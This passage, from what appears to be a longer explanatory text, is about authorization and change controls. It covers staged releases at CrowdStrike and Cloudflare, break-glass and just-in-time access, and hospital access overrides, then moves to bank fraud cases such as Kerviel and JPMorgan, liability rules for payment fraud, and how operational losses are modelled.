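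CrowdStrike sent out descriptions of new attack techniques separately from the sensor's program code, as data files that the sensor reads. It wanted to distribute these files quickly because attackers' methods change quickly. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, which then went out without a staged release. Customers who kept their sensor software a version behind still received the files without delay.

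On 19 July a bug in the validator caused it to pass a file with faulty contents. When the sensor read the file, it tried to use memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed took much longer to recover. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

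CrowdStrike attributes its confidence in the file to a stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier files of the same type. There had been only four earlier files. Even if half of all such files were faulty, four in a row would work about 6% of the time, so their success was very weak evidence that the next one would work. The stress test covered the general template, not the particular file released in July.

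A staged release would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because the affected computers crashed and stopped reporting. CrowdStrike promised to stage releases of these files, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional deployment layers and acceptance checks as completed that August.

### Cloudflare's configuration changes

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar gap. On 5 December 2025, its engineers began to increase the amount of each web request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web-programming tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They released the change gradually, and during the release they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect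 on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.

They did this through a different system, which sends configuration changes to every server within seconds. Turning off the tool triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and some of Cloudflare's servers began returning error pages. The failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. It lasted 25 minutes, although automated alerts arrived within three. If the change had gone to 1% of servers first, the alerts might well have led engineers to stop it there.

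The engineers had used the careful process for the change that looked risky and the fast process for the one that looked harmless. They had also followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, which had worked before, but they had never used it on a rule of this type. A CAB would probably have approved the change too, since switching off an unused testing tool sounds like a typical standard change.

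Cloudflare already knew about the gap. Another configuration change had disrupted its network for more than two hours on 18 November, and the company had not finished the resulting repairs. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that new software had to pass several gates before it reached the whole network, while configuration changes did not. It adds that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary".

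By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration changes in stages, watches for errors and reverses changes that cause them. The company's *Code Orange* progress report says the system now covers most internal configuration changes, including the kind of setting involved in the December outage. If an engineer turned off the same testing tool today, the change would at first reach only a small part of the network, however harmless it seemed.

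## Emergency and temporary access to critical systems

A system that releases changes in stages can break, and engineers then need another way to reach the servers. Any strict gate has the same problem, because it depends on networks, login systems and approvers that can all fail.

Microsoft lists ways a company can lock itself out of Entra, the Microsoft service that manages its logins and permissions. A mobile network may fail, so administrators can't receive the call or text message they need to log in. The last administrator with full powers may leave. A company can also lock itself out if it gives nobody permanent administrator powers, requires approval to activate them, and forgets to name any approvers. Entra then accepts approval from any active administrator, but nobody can become active without approval.

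Companies therefore provide two kinds of exception. Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass, lets someone skip normal approval in an emergency, and others review what they did afterwards. Just-in-time access still requires approval, but grants powerful permissions for a single task and a limited time instead of permanently.

### Break-glass accounts

Suppose a bank's login system fails and the engineer on call can't log in to repair it. The bank has prepared two emergency accounts with full powers and locked their security keys in fireproof safes at separate sites.

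1. The engineer takes a key from one of the safes and logs in from a computer reserved for this purpose.
2. The login sends an alert to the other administrators and the security staff.
3. The system records everything the engineer does.
4. Within a fixed time, say two working days, people who were not involved read the record. They decide whether this was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether each action was necessary.
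5. The bank replaces the key, in case someone has kept access to the old one.

Microsoft recommends most of these precautions. It also advises companies to exempt emergency accounts from login policies that could block them and to keep the accounts' privileges permanently active. Such an account still works when most other access fails, but it would also be unusually valuable to a thief, so the safe, the alert and the review have to make up for the lack of approval.

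Microsoft suggests either shared or individual emergency accounts. With a shared account, the log shows which account acted but not which person, so the bank also needs a record of who opened the safe. Companies sometimes neglect this kind of account. GovTech Review's *State government agencies still struggling with securing user access* describes an Australian case in which a vendor had powerful, unmonitored access to a government system through a generic account.

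Full logging is difficult. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on security, that a record that someone opened a command session doesn't show what they did in it. A knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that record such sessions. Google therefore prefers to give engineers small tools that each do one thing, because log entries such as "restarted server 12" are easy to interpret.

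Emergency access also needs regular testing. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days, and whenever IT staff change, to confirm that authorized people can log in and that doing so triggers an alert. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that skips these drills may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired or someone has disabled the account.

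### Just-in-time access

A company can keep the second approver for unusual jobs that arise while the gate is working. In Google's system, which it described in 2024, engineers are "eligible" for a powerful role but normally have none of its powers.

1. An engineer asks to join the role and gives a business reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress.
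2. Another authorized person approves or rejects the request.
3. The system grants the role for a limited time, typically less than a day, and logs what the engineer does with it.
4. The permission expires automatically.

An engineer who is granted the role five times a year, for eight hours each time, holds its powers for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.5% of the time. A thief who steals the engineer's login at a random moment therefore probably won't have those powers, but can still wait for the next grant, or request one and try to deceive the approver.

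Expiry has to be automatic because people forget to remove access. At FEMA, the US disaster agency, supervisors were supposed to schedule a departing employee's access to end on their last day. Inspectors found that 75% of the former employees' accounts they examined had stayed active after that day, according to HSToday. In New South Wales, a worker on a system upgrade created an unauthorized account with full access to an agency's main finance system, and the agency took several months to disable it, according to techpartner.news' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review*.

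Approving eight hours of broad access means trusting whatever the engineer does with it. Google avoids this where it can by routing commands through an intermediary program called a safe proxy. A command that lists the servers' memory use runs immediately, but one that shuts down a service needs approval from a second person, who knows exactly what will happen. Barrett and colleagues add that approvers may not dare to refuse a manager or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

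Google estimates that it could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated if every change had been made by automation, checked beforehand by software or made through audited break-glass access. The estimate covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much temporary permissions contribute.

Even Google has one way for an engineer to gain access alone. If the company is locked out of its own systems, the engineer can use keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the full session.

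### Exceptions that became routine in Norwegian hospitals

The best figures on how often people use exceptions to access rules come from health care. Norwegian hospitals normally grant staff access to patient records by role and department, but staff can override a refusal by giving a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of one such system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, about 45% of users had overridden a refusal, and staff had opened the records of about half of some 100,000 patients this way.

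*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis by Hystad (2014), gives figures from later Norwegian research. At eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used the general override 54,096 times in one month. At five minutes per review, checking them all would take about 4,500 hours a month, or some 30 full-time reviewers. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15% of all documents opened. A third of the heaviest users there made no conscious choice among the listed reasons, so a reviewer would learn little from the reasons they recorded. Røstad and Edsberg likewise concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because of its size and the uninformative reasons.

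Many of the overrides were for ordinary work that the access rules had not anticipated, such as treating a patient who had moved between departments. In a survey of 395 health workers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said a lack of access had prevented them from doing tasks. But 17.6% admitted reading a record at least once without a professional reason. The log therefore probably mixes many legitimate overrides with some snooping, and a standard reason chosen from a menu doesn't distinguish between them.

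Hystad describes a hospital trust that widened normal access, partly because staff found the overrides cumbersome. Widening access reduces the number of exceptions without making the records safer, since a nurse who once had to give a reason no longer does. Røstad and Edsberg proposed the better remedy of using the informative reasons to work out what staff need and building it into the normal rules. Barrett and colleagues similarly treat repeated break-glass use for the same task as a sign that engineers lack a safe tool for it.

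Hystad notes that hospitals allow access when in doubt, because a missing record can endanger a patient, while banking systems normally refuse it. Exceptions are therefore probably rarer in banks, so the hospital percentages should not be applied to them. Banks do not seem to publish comparable figures for emergency changes or privileged access.

Official audits of other IT systems mostly show whether anyone could review privileged activity, not how often staff use exceptions. The US tax authority's inspector general, TIGTA (2023), found that in June 2023, 125 (35%) of the 356 systems the authority requires to keep application logs were not sending the required records to the central store. Records were also missing for three of the seven systems that inspectors examined closely. USPS OIG's *Privileged Account Management* found that the US Postal Service could not identify all its privileged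 accounts and that those responsible for three systems were not keeping the necessary logs.

### How exceptions limit the value of a gate

Suppose a bank's engineers attempt 100,000 privileged operations a year, and one in 1,000 would do serious harm. If every operation goes through a gate that misses 10% of those, ten harmful operations take effect each year.

If 2% of operations skip the gate and nobody reviews them, the two harmful ones among those 2,000 take effect. The gate misses another 9.8 harmful operations among the rest, for a total of 11.8. The table shows how the total changes with a better gate or more exceptions.

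| Share of operations that skip the gate | Gate misses 10% | Gate misses 1% | Gate misses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 11.8 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 15% | 23.5 | 15.9 | 15 |

In general, if a share h of operations is harmful, a share x skips the gate and the gate misses a share m, the proportion of operations that do harm is

h × (x + (1 − x) × m).

Even if m fell to zero, the risk would still be h × x. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% reduces the risk by 90% when there are no exceptions, by about 75% when exceptions make up 2% of operations, and by only about a third when they make up 15%. At 15%, the bank would do better to spend its money on reducing exceptions.

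The example assumes that exceptions are no more dangerous than other operations, which is probably too optimistic. Engineers hurry in an emergency, and a thief who knows about the emergency account will prefer it. If operations that skip the gate were ten times as likely to be harmful, the 2% that skip it would include 20 harmful operations a year, twice as many as the gate lets through.

Review lowers the floor only if it comes in time to undo or limit the damage. Reviewers can restore a changed setting, but they usually can't recall a Fedwire payment. If they reverse 60% of the harmful exceptions, the floor in the 2% case falls from two a year to 0.8. Review may also deter employees who know a colleague will read the log.

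### Facebook's outage

A bank could eliminate this floor by abolishing exceptions, but it might then be unable to repair its own systems. Facebook's emergency access failed on 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than six hours, according to the Uptime Institute.

Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that connects its data centers. Someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity, and it disconnected all of the data centers instead. A tool that checks commands to prevent such mistakes failed to stop this one because of a bug.

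The disconnection then disabled the tools and connections engineers needed to fix it. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the data centers. They all withdrew, which broke many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate. The engineers' normal remote access and the "out-of-band" network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main one fails, were also down.

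Facebook had to send people to the data centers. This took extra time because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify, even on site. Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed or how much of the delay came from physical security. It also declined to give Communications of the ACM more details about the faulty tool.

Facebook regularly ran drills that shut down a service, a data center or a whole region. These drills helped its engineers restart everything without overloading the power supply, but they had never practised losing the whole backbone. Such a drill might have revealed that the emergency route would fail along with the normal one. Microsoft advises companies to ensure an emergency login device can communicate over at least two networks with no common cause of failure.

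In its account, Facebook defends the physical security, arguing that better protection every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for the locked buildings, but an independent network and a more realistic drill would have sped up recovery without making the buildings easier to break into.

### Measuring whether an exception path is sound

A company can judge an exception path by how often people use it, what share of uses is reviewed, how long the reviews take, and what share of uses turns out to be unjustified. It also needs to record how long an authorized person takes to gain access in a drill. Otherwise, a path that nobody uses because it no longer works would appear to have no problems.

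The share of operations that use emergency access is most informative when broken down by team and reason. A team that accounts for half of all exceptions may lack a tool it needs, or may be in the habit of bypassing normal authorization.

Google audits every grant of access to its most sensitive services, which is feasible because there are few of them. Organizations with more exceptions need a way to choose which ones to review. The University of Michigan's hospitals logged more than 4 million accesses to records in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), which proposes that software find explanations for routine accesses and people examine the rest. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* reports that Denmark checks a random sample of its health-record logs twice a year and finds a small number of abuses. Denmark also sends patients a letter when a doctor who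 isn't treating them has opened their record, which alerts the person most likely to recognize an improper access.

The later a review happens, the longer misuse can continue. Barrett and colleagues describe a team at Google that discusses the past week's break-glass events at a weekly meeting. On that schedule, the average event is reviewed after three and a half days. That is soon enough to discourage bad habits but too slow to stop a thief, so the immediate alert is still necessary.

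The share of emergency access found unjustified depends on who reviews it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that teammates review break-glass use because they know which actions the work requires. They also recommend that a central team look for intruders, whose actions may seem harmless to each team separately. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, considers log checks ineffective unless reviewers have guidelines on what counts as unauthorized access.

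A review that finds no misuse in a sample can also miss many improper accesses. If reviewers examined a random 300 of the 54,096 monthly overrides in central Norway and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper limit), or about 540 improper accesses a month.

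## Detection after the fact and liability for losses

How much a late review costs depends on how quickly the harm builds up. Suppose an employee steals €1,000 a day, and auditors examine the accounts every D days with a chance d of noticing the theft each time. On average, the theft continues for

D × (1/d − 1/2)

days. If the auditors come every 30 days and notice the theft half the time, that is 45 days, or €45,000. Perfect monthly reviews would reduce the loss to €15,000, but weekly reviews no better than the original ones would reduce it to €10,500. Frequent reviews help this much only if each one gives a fresh chance of detection. An auditor who accepts a false explanation in March will probably accept it again in April.

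An unauthorized trading position can lose money faster than this slow theft but more slowly than a forged Fedwire payment, which takes the whole sum at once. A trader who secretly buys €1 billion of shares has lost nothing yet, and the bank can still sell them. If the price typically moves 1% a day, the bank gains or loses about €10 million each day until it sells. The position may well make money for months, and during that time nobody has an obvious reason to look for it.

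### Reconciliation, confirmation, limits and holds

Banks find hidden positions and false payments mainly by comparing their own records with someone else's. A daily reconciliation works as follows.

1. Software takes the bank's list of trades or payments at a fixed time.
2. It takes the corresponding statement from an outside source, such as an exchange.
3. It pairs the entries by account, amount and date.
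4. It lists the differences, which bankers call breaks.
5. Staff find the cause of each break and correct the records.

Most breaks come from typing errors and delays, so the staff who clear them rarely expect fraud.

Confirmation means asking the counterparty, the other party to a trade, whether it agreed to the trade. This can expose an invented trade before any money is due, as long as the trader doesn't control how the question reaches the counterparty. Limit monitoring compares a desk's total risk with a cap and reports any excess. A holding period, such as a delay on the first payment to a new payee, gives the other controls time to work. If half the defrauded customers realize what has happened within a day, a one-day hold could save up to half the money.

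### Société Générale's 74 alerts

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion through the trades of one employee, Jérôme Kerviel, despite having reconciliations, confirmations and limits. *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inspectors, explains how he avoided these controls.

Kerviel's job involved buying and selling closely related products, so that gains on one would roughly offset losses on the other. From 2005 he also made large one-sided bets on shares and stock indexes. He hid them by entering invented trades in the opposite direction, and the inspectors found 947 of these. His manager checked that the desk's net position was within its €125 million limit, but the invented trades cancelled out the real ones in that figure.

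Kerviel chose types of trade that the bank confirmed late or not at all. If a trade had a start date well in the future, the bank contacted the counterparty only a few days before that date. If the counterparty was another company in the group, the bank didn't ask for confirmation. Kerviel cancelled each invented trade before anyone checked it and entered another. He also had to hide his profits, so on 1 March 2007 he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, which produced a fictitious loss of €22.7 million.

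The bank's controls repeatedly detected signs of Kerviel's fraud. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about his trades between June 2006 and January 2008, and linked 39 of them directly to the fraud.

| Control | Alerts | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Blamed recording problems, told Kerviel and his superiors, and waited for the figure to return to normal |
| Trading records against the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
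| Trading records against the back office | 10 | Did not verify what he told them |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Accounts of different group companies | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Other controls | 14 | Mostly cleared the discrepancy; one alert led to the discovery |

One of Kerviel's invented trades was due to mature on a Saturday. In June 2007, two discrepancies between group companies' accounts came to €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. When staff asked about such anomalies, Kerviel gave an explanation, sometimes supported by a forged email, or cancelled the trade. The discrepancy then disappeared and staff closed the alert.

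The inspectors found few breaches of procedure. The procedures required staff to clear discrepancies, but generally did not require them to verify a trader's explanation or report a large anomaly to their superiors. Kerviel could therefore satisfy the procedures by changing the records himself.

Some of the evidence reached staff who were not responsible for checking it. From April 2007, Kerviel's trading accounted for about a quarter of the deposits his division owed its clearing firm in Frankfurt, and for as much as 60% in early November. The clearing firm's daily statement listed the deposit for each account, but these staff used only the total.

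Spot checks might have been enough to catch Kerviel before the loss. Of the 39 directly linked alerts, 36 came before January 2008, when he built the position that caused it. If staff had chosen one alert in twenty at random and demanded proof from somebody other than Kerviel, they would have had an 84% chance of investigating at least one of the 36. If only half of those alerts could have exposed him, the chance of investigating at least one that could would have been 60%.

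Compulsory holidays might also have exposed Kerviel's invented trades, because he had to keep replacing them before their confirmation dates. Four times, a manager formally raised his reluctance to take leave, but did not make him take it.

### The trades he could not cancel in time

On 31 December 2007, Kerviel's hidden bets were about €1.5 billion in profit, and he had closed the ones on stock indexes. The bank would have made a profit if it had caught him that day. Between 2 and 18 January, he bet €49 billion on a rise in European share indexes.

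Early in January Kerviel also changed the counterparty on eight invented trades from a group company to an outside broker. On 7 January, the risk department's system showed an implausibly large exposure to that broker. An employee asked him about it the next day and later admitted not having understood the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department closed the alert on the 10th.

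But the eight trades were already in the data that accounting staff used to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. Cancelling the trades did not remove them from that calculation. On 15 January the result came out far too high, and the staff kept questioning Kerviel because his explanations made no sense to them. He named a different counterparty and forged a confirmation from it. On Saturday 19 January, the bank contacted the supposed counterparty and discovered that the trades were fictitious. It found the real positions the next day and sold them over the following three days, at a loss of €6.4 billion. The earlier profit brought the net loss down to €4.9 billion.

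If Kerviel built the position at an even pace, it stood at about €19 billion on 8 January. If the bank had called the broker that day, it would have had much less to sell.

The inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know about the hidden positions, but they found signs that an assistant had helped him and left that question to the courts. Kerviel has always insisted that his superiors knew. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* quotes a later report in the case, according to which it is doubtful that his direct superior could have been unaware, given the growing number of alerts in 2007. If that report is right, sending more alerts to his managers would not have helped, and the bank needed to send alerts to somebody outside the trading business.

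In Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), the bank promised to review its alert procedures so that information would reach the right level of management. It also promised biometric logins, which would have done little to stop Kerviel, since the inspectors found no evidence that he had used a colleague's login without that person's knowledge.

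### JPMorgan's breached limits

In 2012, managers at JPMorgan knew that the bank was over its risk limits. London traders in its Chief Investment Office had built an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In its 2013 report on the "whale trades", a Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

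One limit applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank might lose on a bad day. When the traders' position pushed the figure over the limit in January, the bank raised the limit temporarily. It then adopted a new formula that roughly halved the estimate for the Chief Investment Office. This ended the breach without reducing the position.

Kerviel cleared alerts by falsifying the data, while JPMorgan cleared one by changing the limit and the formula. In both cases somebody could close the alert without reducing the risk. A stricter rule would require traders to cut the position within, say, two days unless someone outside the business approved a written exception with an expiry date. A bank could also keep running the old formula alongside a new one until any existing breach had ended.

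JPMorgan breached its limits about four times per working day on average. At that rate, staff may come to see breaches as normal, and some of the limits may have been poorly chosen. A bank that wants a compulsory response to every breach would need fewer limits.

### Who gains from a better check

A bank decides how much to spend on checks partly by how much of the loss it would have to bear. The break-even rule assumed that the whole loss L falls on the bank. If it bears only a share b, the check saves the bank money only when

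b × p × L × d > c.

According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in the EEA in 2024, so b was about 15% on average. At 15%, the break-even amount for the €5 check in the earlier example rises from about €83,000 to about €556,000. Between those amounts, the check would save more than it costs, but most of the saving would go to customers.

Customers bore 38% of the losses on card payments, although their share was 12% in some countries and more than 87% in others. The EBA attributes the high figure for credit transfers mainly to scams in which customers make the payment themselves. Banks also care about their reputation and their regulator, so the calculation underestimates how much they would check.

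### A customer who declined dual control

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, determines who pays when a thief sends a false wire order from a business account. The bank normally bears the loss. It can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed both that procedure and the customer's written instructions in good faith. The loss also falls on the customer if the customer turned down a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under a weaker one.

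Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for house buyers, lost $440,000 under this last rule. *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014) describes four protections the bank offered: passwords, software that recognized the customer's computers, a daily limit and dual control. Choice declined the limit and signed a waiver of dual control.

In November 2009, Choice forwarded a warning about online theft to the bank and asked whether it could limit foreign wires. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. Choice refused because one employee was often alone in the office. The following March, a thief used a virus to copy an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer, then sent the money to Cyprus.

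The appeals court ruled that Choice had to bear the loss. The employee who was often alone was not authorized to send wires. The two who were authorized worked full time, so one could have entered a payment in the morning and the other could have approved it in the afternoon. With dual control, the thief's order would also have appeared in a queue as a payment nobody recognized.

Wollman reasoned that only one in a few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it, so two employees at one company would rarely both click. If the rate were one in 3,000 and the two clicks were independent, the chance would be one in nine million. The real chance is probably much higher, because colleagues often receive the same email and a virus may spread between their computers, but it would still be far lower than with one employee.

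Choice also argued that the bank should have had a person check each payment for anything odd. The thief had written "invoice:equipment" on the order, although an escrow company has little use for equipment. The court replied that a bank with about 400,000 checking-account customers could not be expected to know each one's business.

Article 4A thus gives a bank a strong reason to offer a good control and get a signature from any customer who refuses it. It gives the bank less reason to make refusal difficult or to add monitoring beyond the agreed procedure. In the Patco case, the same law exposed the bank to the loss because its procedure was not reasonable. The customer also has a clear incentive, but only if it understands the waiver. Choice may also have had to pay BancorpSouth's legal fees, and Krebs on Security reported that legal experts expected the ruling to discourage other victims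 from suing.

### Britain's refunds for deceived payers

Since 7 October 2024, British payment providers have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into sending money within the UK to a thief. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the provider may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving providers split the cost equally, so a bank now loses money if it lets thieves open accounts. A provider can refuse a claim if the customer took too little care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning.

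The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses covered by the rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of the value of these scams, including losses the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across providers, partly because they recorded scams differently.

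Victims received refunds, and the amount stolen also fell. In the first year of the refund rule, the monthly value of scams sent over Faster Payments, Britain's instant-payment system, was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Providers spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million.

Frontier Economics credits the rule with at least part of the fall. Providers said it had led them to strengthen their controls, and fraud fell most at those where it had been highest. That pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because firms with unusually high figures one year tend to move closer to the average the next, even without a new rule. The rule also applied to every provider at once, so there was no comparison group. Some thieves may have moved to payments the rule didn't cover.

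The regulator's own totals show refunds rising over time. The Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on* reports £112 million after nine months, and The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports £173 million after a year. Together with the 18-month total, these figures imply an average of about £37 million a quarter over the first nine months and £72 million a quarter most recently. Refunds were likely to rise even if fraud was falling, because scams from before October 2024 don't count and victims can take months to notice a scam. Investment scams take especially long to notice, so the 21% estimate may change as more victims come forward.

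### Whether refunds make customers careless

Supporters of the rule argue that banks are better placed than customers to prevent this fraud. A bank can see that an account opened last week has received payments from twelve strangers, and it can delay the next payment. Critics reply that people who expect a refund have less reason to heed a warning, and that some will falsely report a scam to claim money.

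So far the evidence favours the supporters. Frontier Economics found no sign that changes in customers' behaviour had affected the level of fraud, and the regulator says providers rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. Claims also fell, though some people had feared a surge. Vixio's *UK's Payment Systems Regulator Hails Promising Start* reports about 46,000 in the first three months, down from a previous quarterly average of 56,000.

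None of these figures settles the question. The 46,000 figure excludes scams from before the start date, so it was bound to be low. A low rejection rate could mean that customers are careful, or that providers find carelessness hard to prove. A survey cited by Frontier Economics found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. People who don't know they are insured can't become careless because of it, so carelessness could grow as awareness spreads.

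The £100 deduction is meant to give customers a reason to take care, but it is only 1% of a £10,000 loss. A larger deduction would strengthen the incentive but also punish careful people who were deceived by a skilled scammer. Being scammed distresses most victims, so they have a reason to avoid it even with a full refund. This makes carelessness less likely than with insurance for losses that cause little distress.

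The EU is moving part of the way towards the British approach. Under the new Payment Services Regulation, banks would have to refund customers deceived by a caller posing as their bank. The British rule also covers other deceptions, such as fake investments and fraudulent sellers who never deliver the goods.

### Personal responsibility

Britain also holds individual managers responsible for controls. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, a bank must name the senior manager responsible for each main part of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not ensured that TSB obtained enough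 evidence that its main supplier was ready.

Refund rules affect a manager only through the bank's profits, whereas a personal fine applies even if the bank can easily afford the loss. A personal fine also gives someone a reason to ask for evidence before closing an alert, which nobody at Société Générale was required to do. But managers may protect themselves by collecting signatures and reports, since those are the easiest way to prove they took reasonable steps. Société Générale's staff could have produced a record of nearly every alert about Kerviel, with his explanation attached.

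## Measuring whether authorization controls prevent losses

Signed alerts show that a bank operated its controls, but not that the controls prevented losses. Suppose a bank starts requiring a second approval for payments above €10,000, and its payment losses fall from €5 million one year to €3 million the next. To attribute the €2 million reduction to the approvals, the bank would have to know what it would have lost without them. It can only estimate that from its earlier losses, losses on payments that skipped the check, or losses at other banks.

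### Operational loss data

Banks record such losses as operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, rather than from bad loans or falling markets. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, sorts operational losses into seven types.

| Event type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Kerviel's invented trades at Société Générale |
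| External fraud | The theft from Patco's account |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | A discrimination claim |
| Clients, products and business practices | Compensation for misleading customers |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood or a terrorist attack |
| Business disruption and system failures | Swedbank's outage |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders |

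The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) divides the types further. Internal fraud, for instance, includes trades that an employee deliberately fails to report.

These categories describe what went wrong, but not which control failed. A bank files a mistaken payment under "execution" whether a checker approved it without reviewing it, somebody bypassed the checker or the amount was too small to need one. Many operational losses also have little to do with authorization. *The Determinants of Operational Losses* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2008) analysed 1,159 publicly reported losses at American financial firms. Of these, 47% concerned clients, products and business practices, and a second signature on payments would prevent few of those.

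Banks also leave small losses out of their loss data. The usual minimum under the Basel rules is €20,000, and ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* notes that countries may choose a higher one. A control that prevents a thousand thefts of €15,000 saves €15 million without changing the loss data.

ORX is a consortium of financial firms that pool their loss records. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with total losses of €674 billion, or about €520,000 per event. A bank that looked only at total losses, which in 2025 were the lowest in five years, would have missed that the average technology failure cost nearly three times as much as before.

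### Why a few huge losses dominate

The standard model treats a year's losses as a random number of random amounts:

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of losses in the year, and each X is the size of one loss. A bank uses both to estimate how much it could lose in a bad year.

1. It draws a value of N at random, based on how often it has had losses.
2. It draws N loss sizes from a curve fitted to past losses.
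3. It adds them up to get one simulated year.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times and looks at the worst years.

A control can act on either part of the model. Requiring a second approval mainly reduces N, while a limit on payment size reduces the largest values of X.

According to Financial IT, the ten largest events cost €5.9 billion, or 29% of the total losses that ORX's banks reported for 2021. The average event cost €236,717. These figures imply about 86,000 events in all, so the ten largest were roughly one in every 8,600.

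*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives a simple example of losses whose average is infinite. If U is a number picked at random between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1/U million euros, the chance that a loss exceeds €10 million is one in 10, and the chance that it exceeds €100 million is one in 100. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so losses of €1–10 million, losses of €10–100 million, and each tenfold range after that add the same amount to the average, about €2.3 million. Because the ranges go on forever, the average is infinite.

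*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines what such extreme models mean for banks. A bank can't lose an infinite amount, but the average of its past losses is still a poor guide to future losses if most of the expected cost comes from a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

A firm limit on the size of a single loss makes the average finite. In the example, if no loss could exceed €M million, the average loss would be €(1 + ln M) million, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average is €10.2 million with a limit of €10 billion and €5.6 million with a limit of €100 million. Halving the number of losses would save slightly more in an average year than lowering the limit from €10 billion to €100 million, but the bank could still lose €10 billion at once.

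The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. ORX's earlier report, *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*, put banks' losses for one year at €13.8 billion, against a five-year average of €23.8 billion. ORX took this as a sign of better risk management, which may be partly right, since it found fewer losses from misconduct and faulty transactions. But avoiding ten events like the largest of 2021 would explain more than half the gap.

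### Why regulators dropped banks' own models

Banks have to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much they needed for operational losses. The amount had to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000.

No bank has 1,000 years of data, so it has to extrapolate from a fitted curve, and small differences in the curve greatly change the result. Suppose a bank has 20 losses above €1 million each year, and the chance that such a loss exceeds €x million is 1/x^a. If a is 1, as in the example above, the bank has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss above about €20 billion. But with ten years of data, the bank can only tell that a probably lies between 0.86 and 1.14. It would need about €6 billion of capital if a is 1.14 and nearly €100 billion if a is 0.86, so two careful banks with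 identical risks could reach very different answers.

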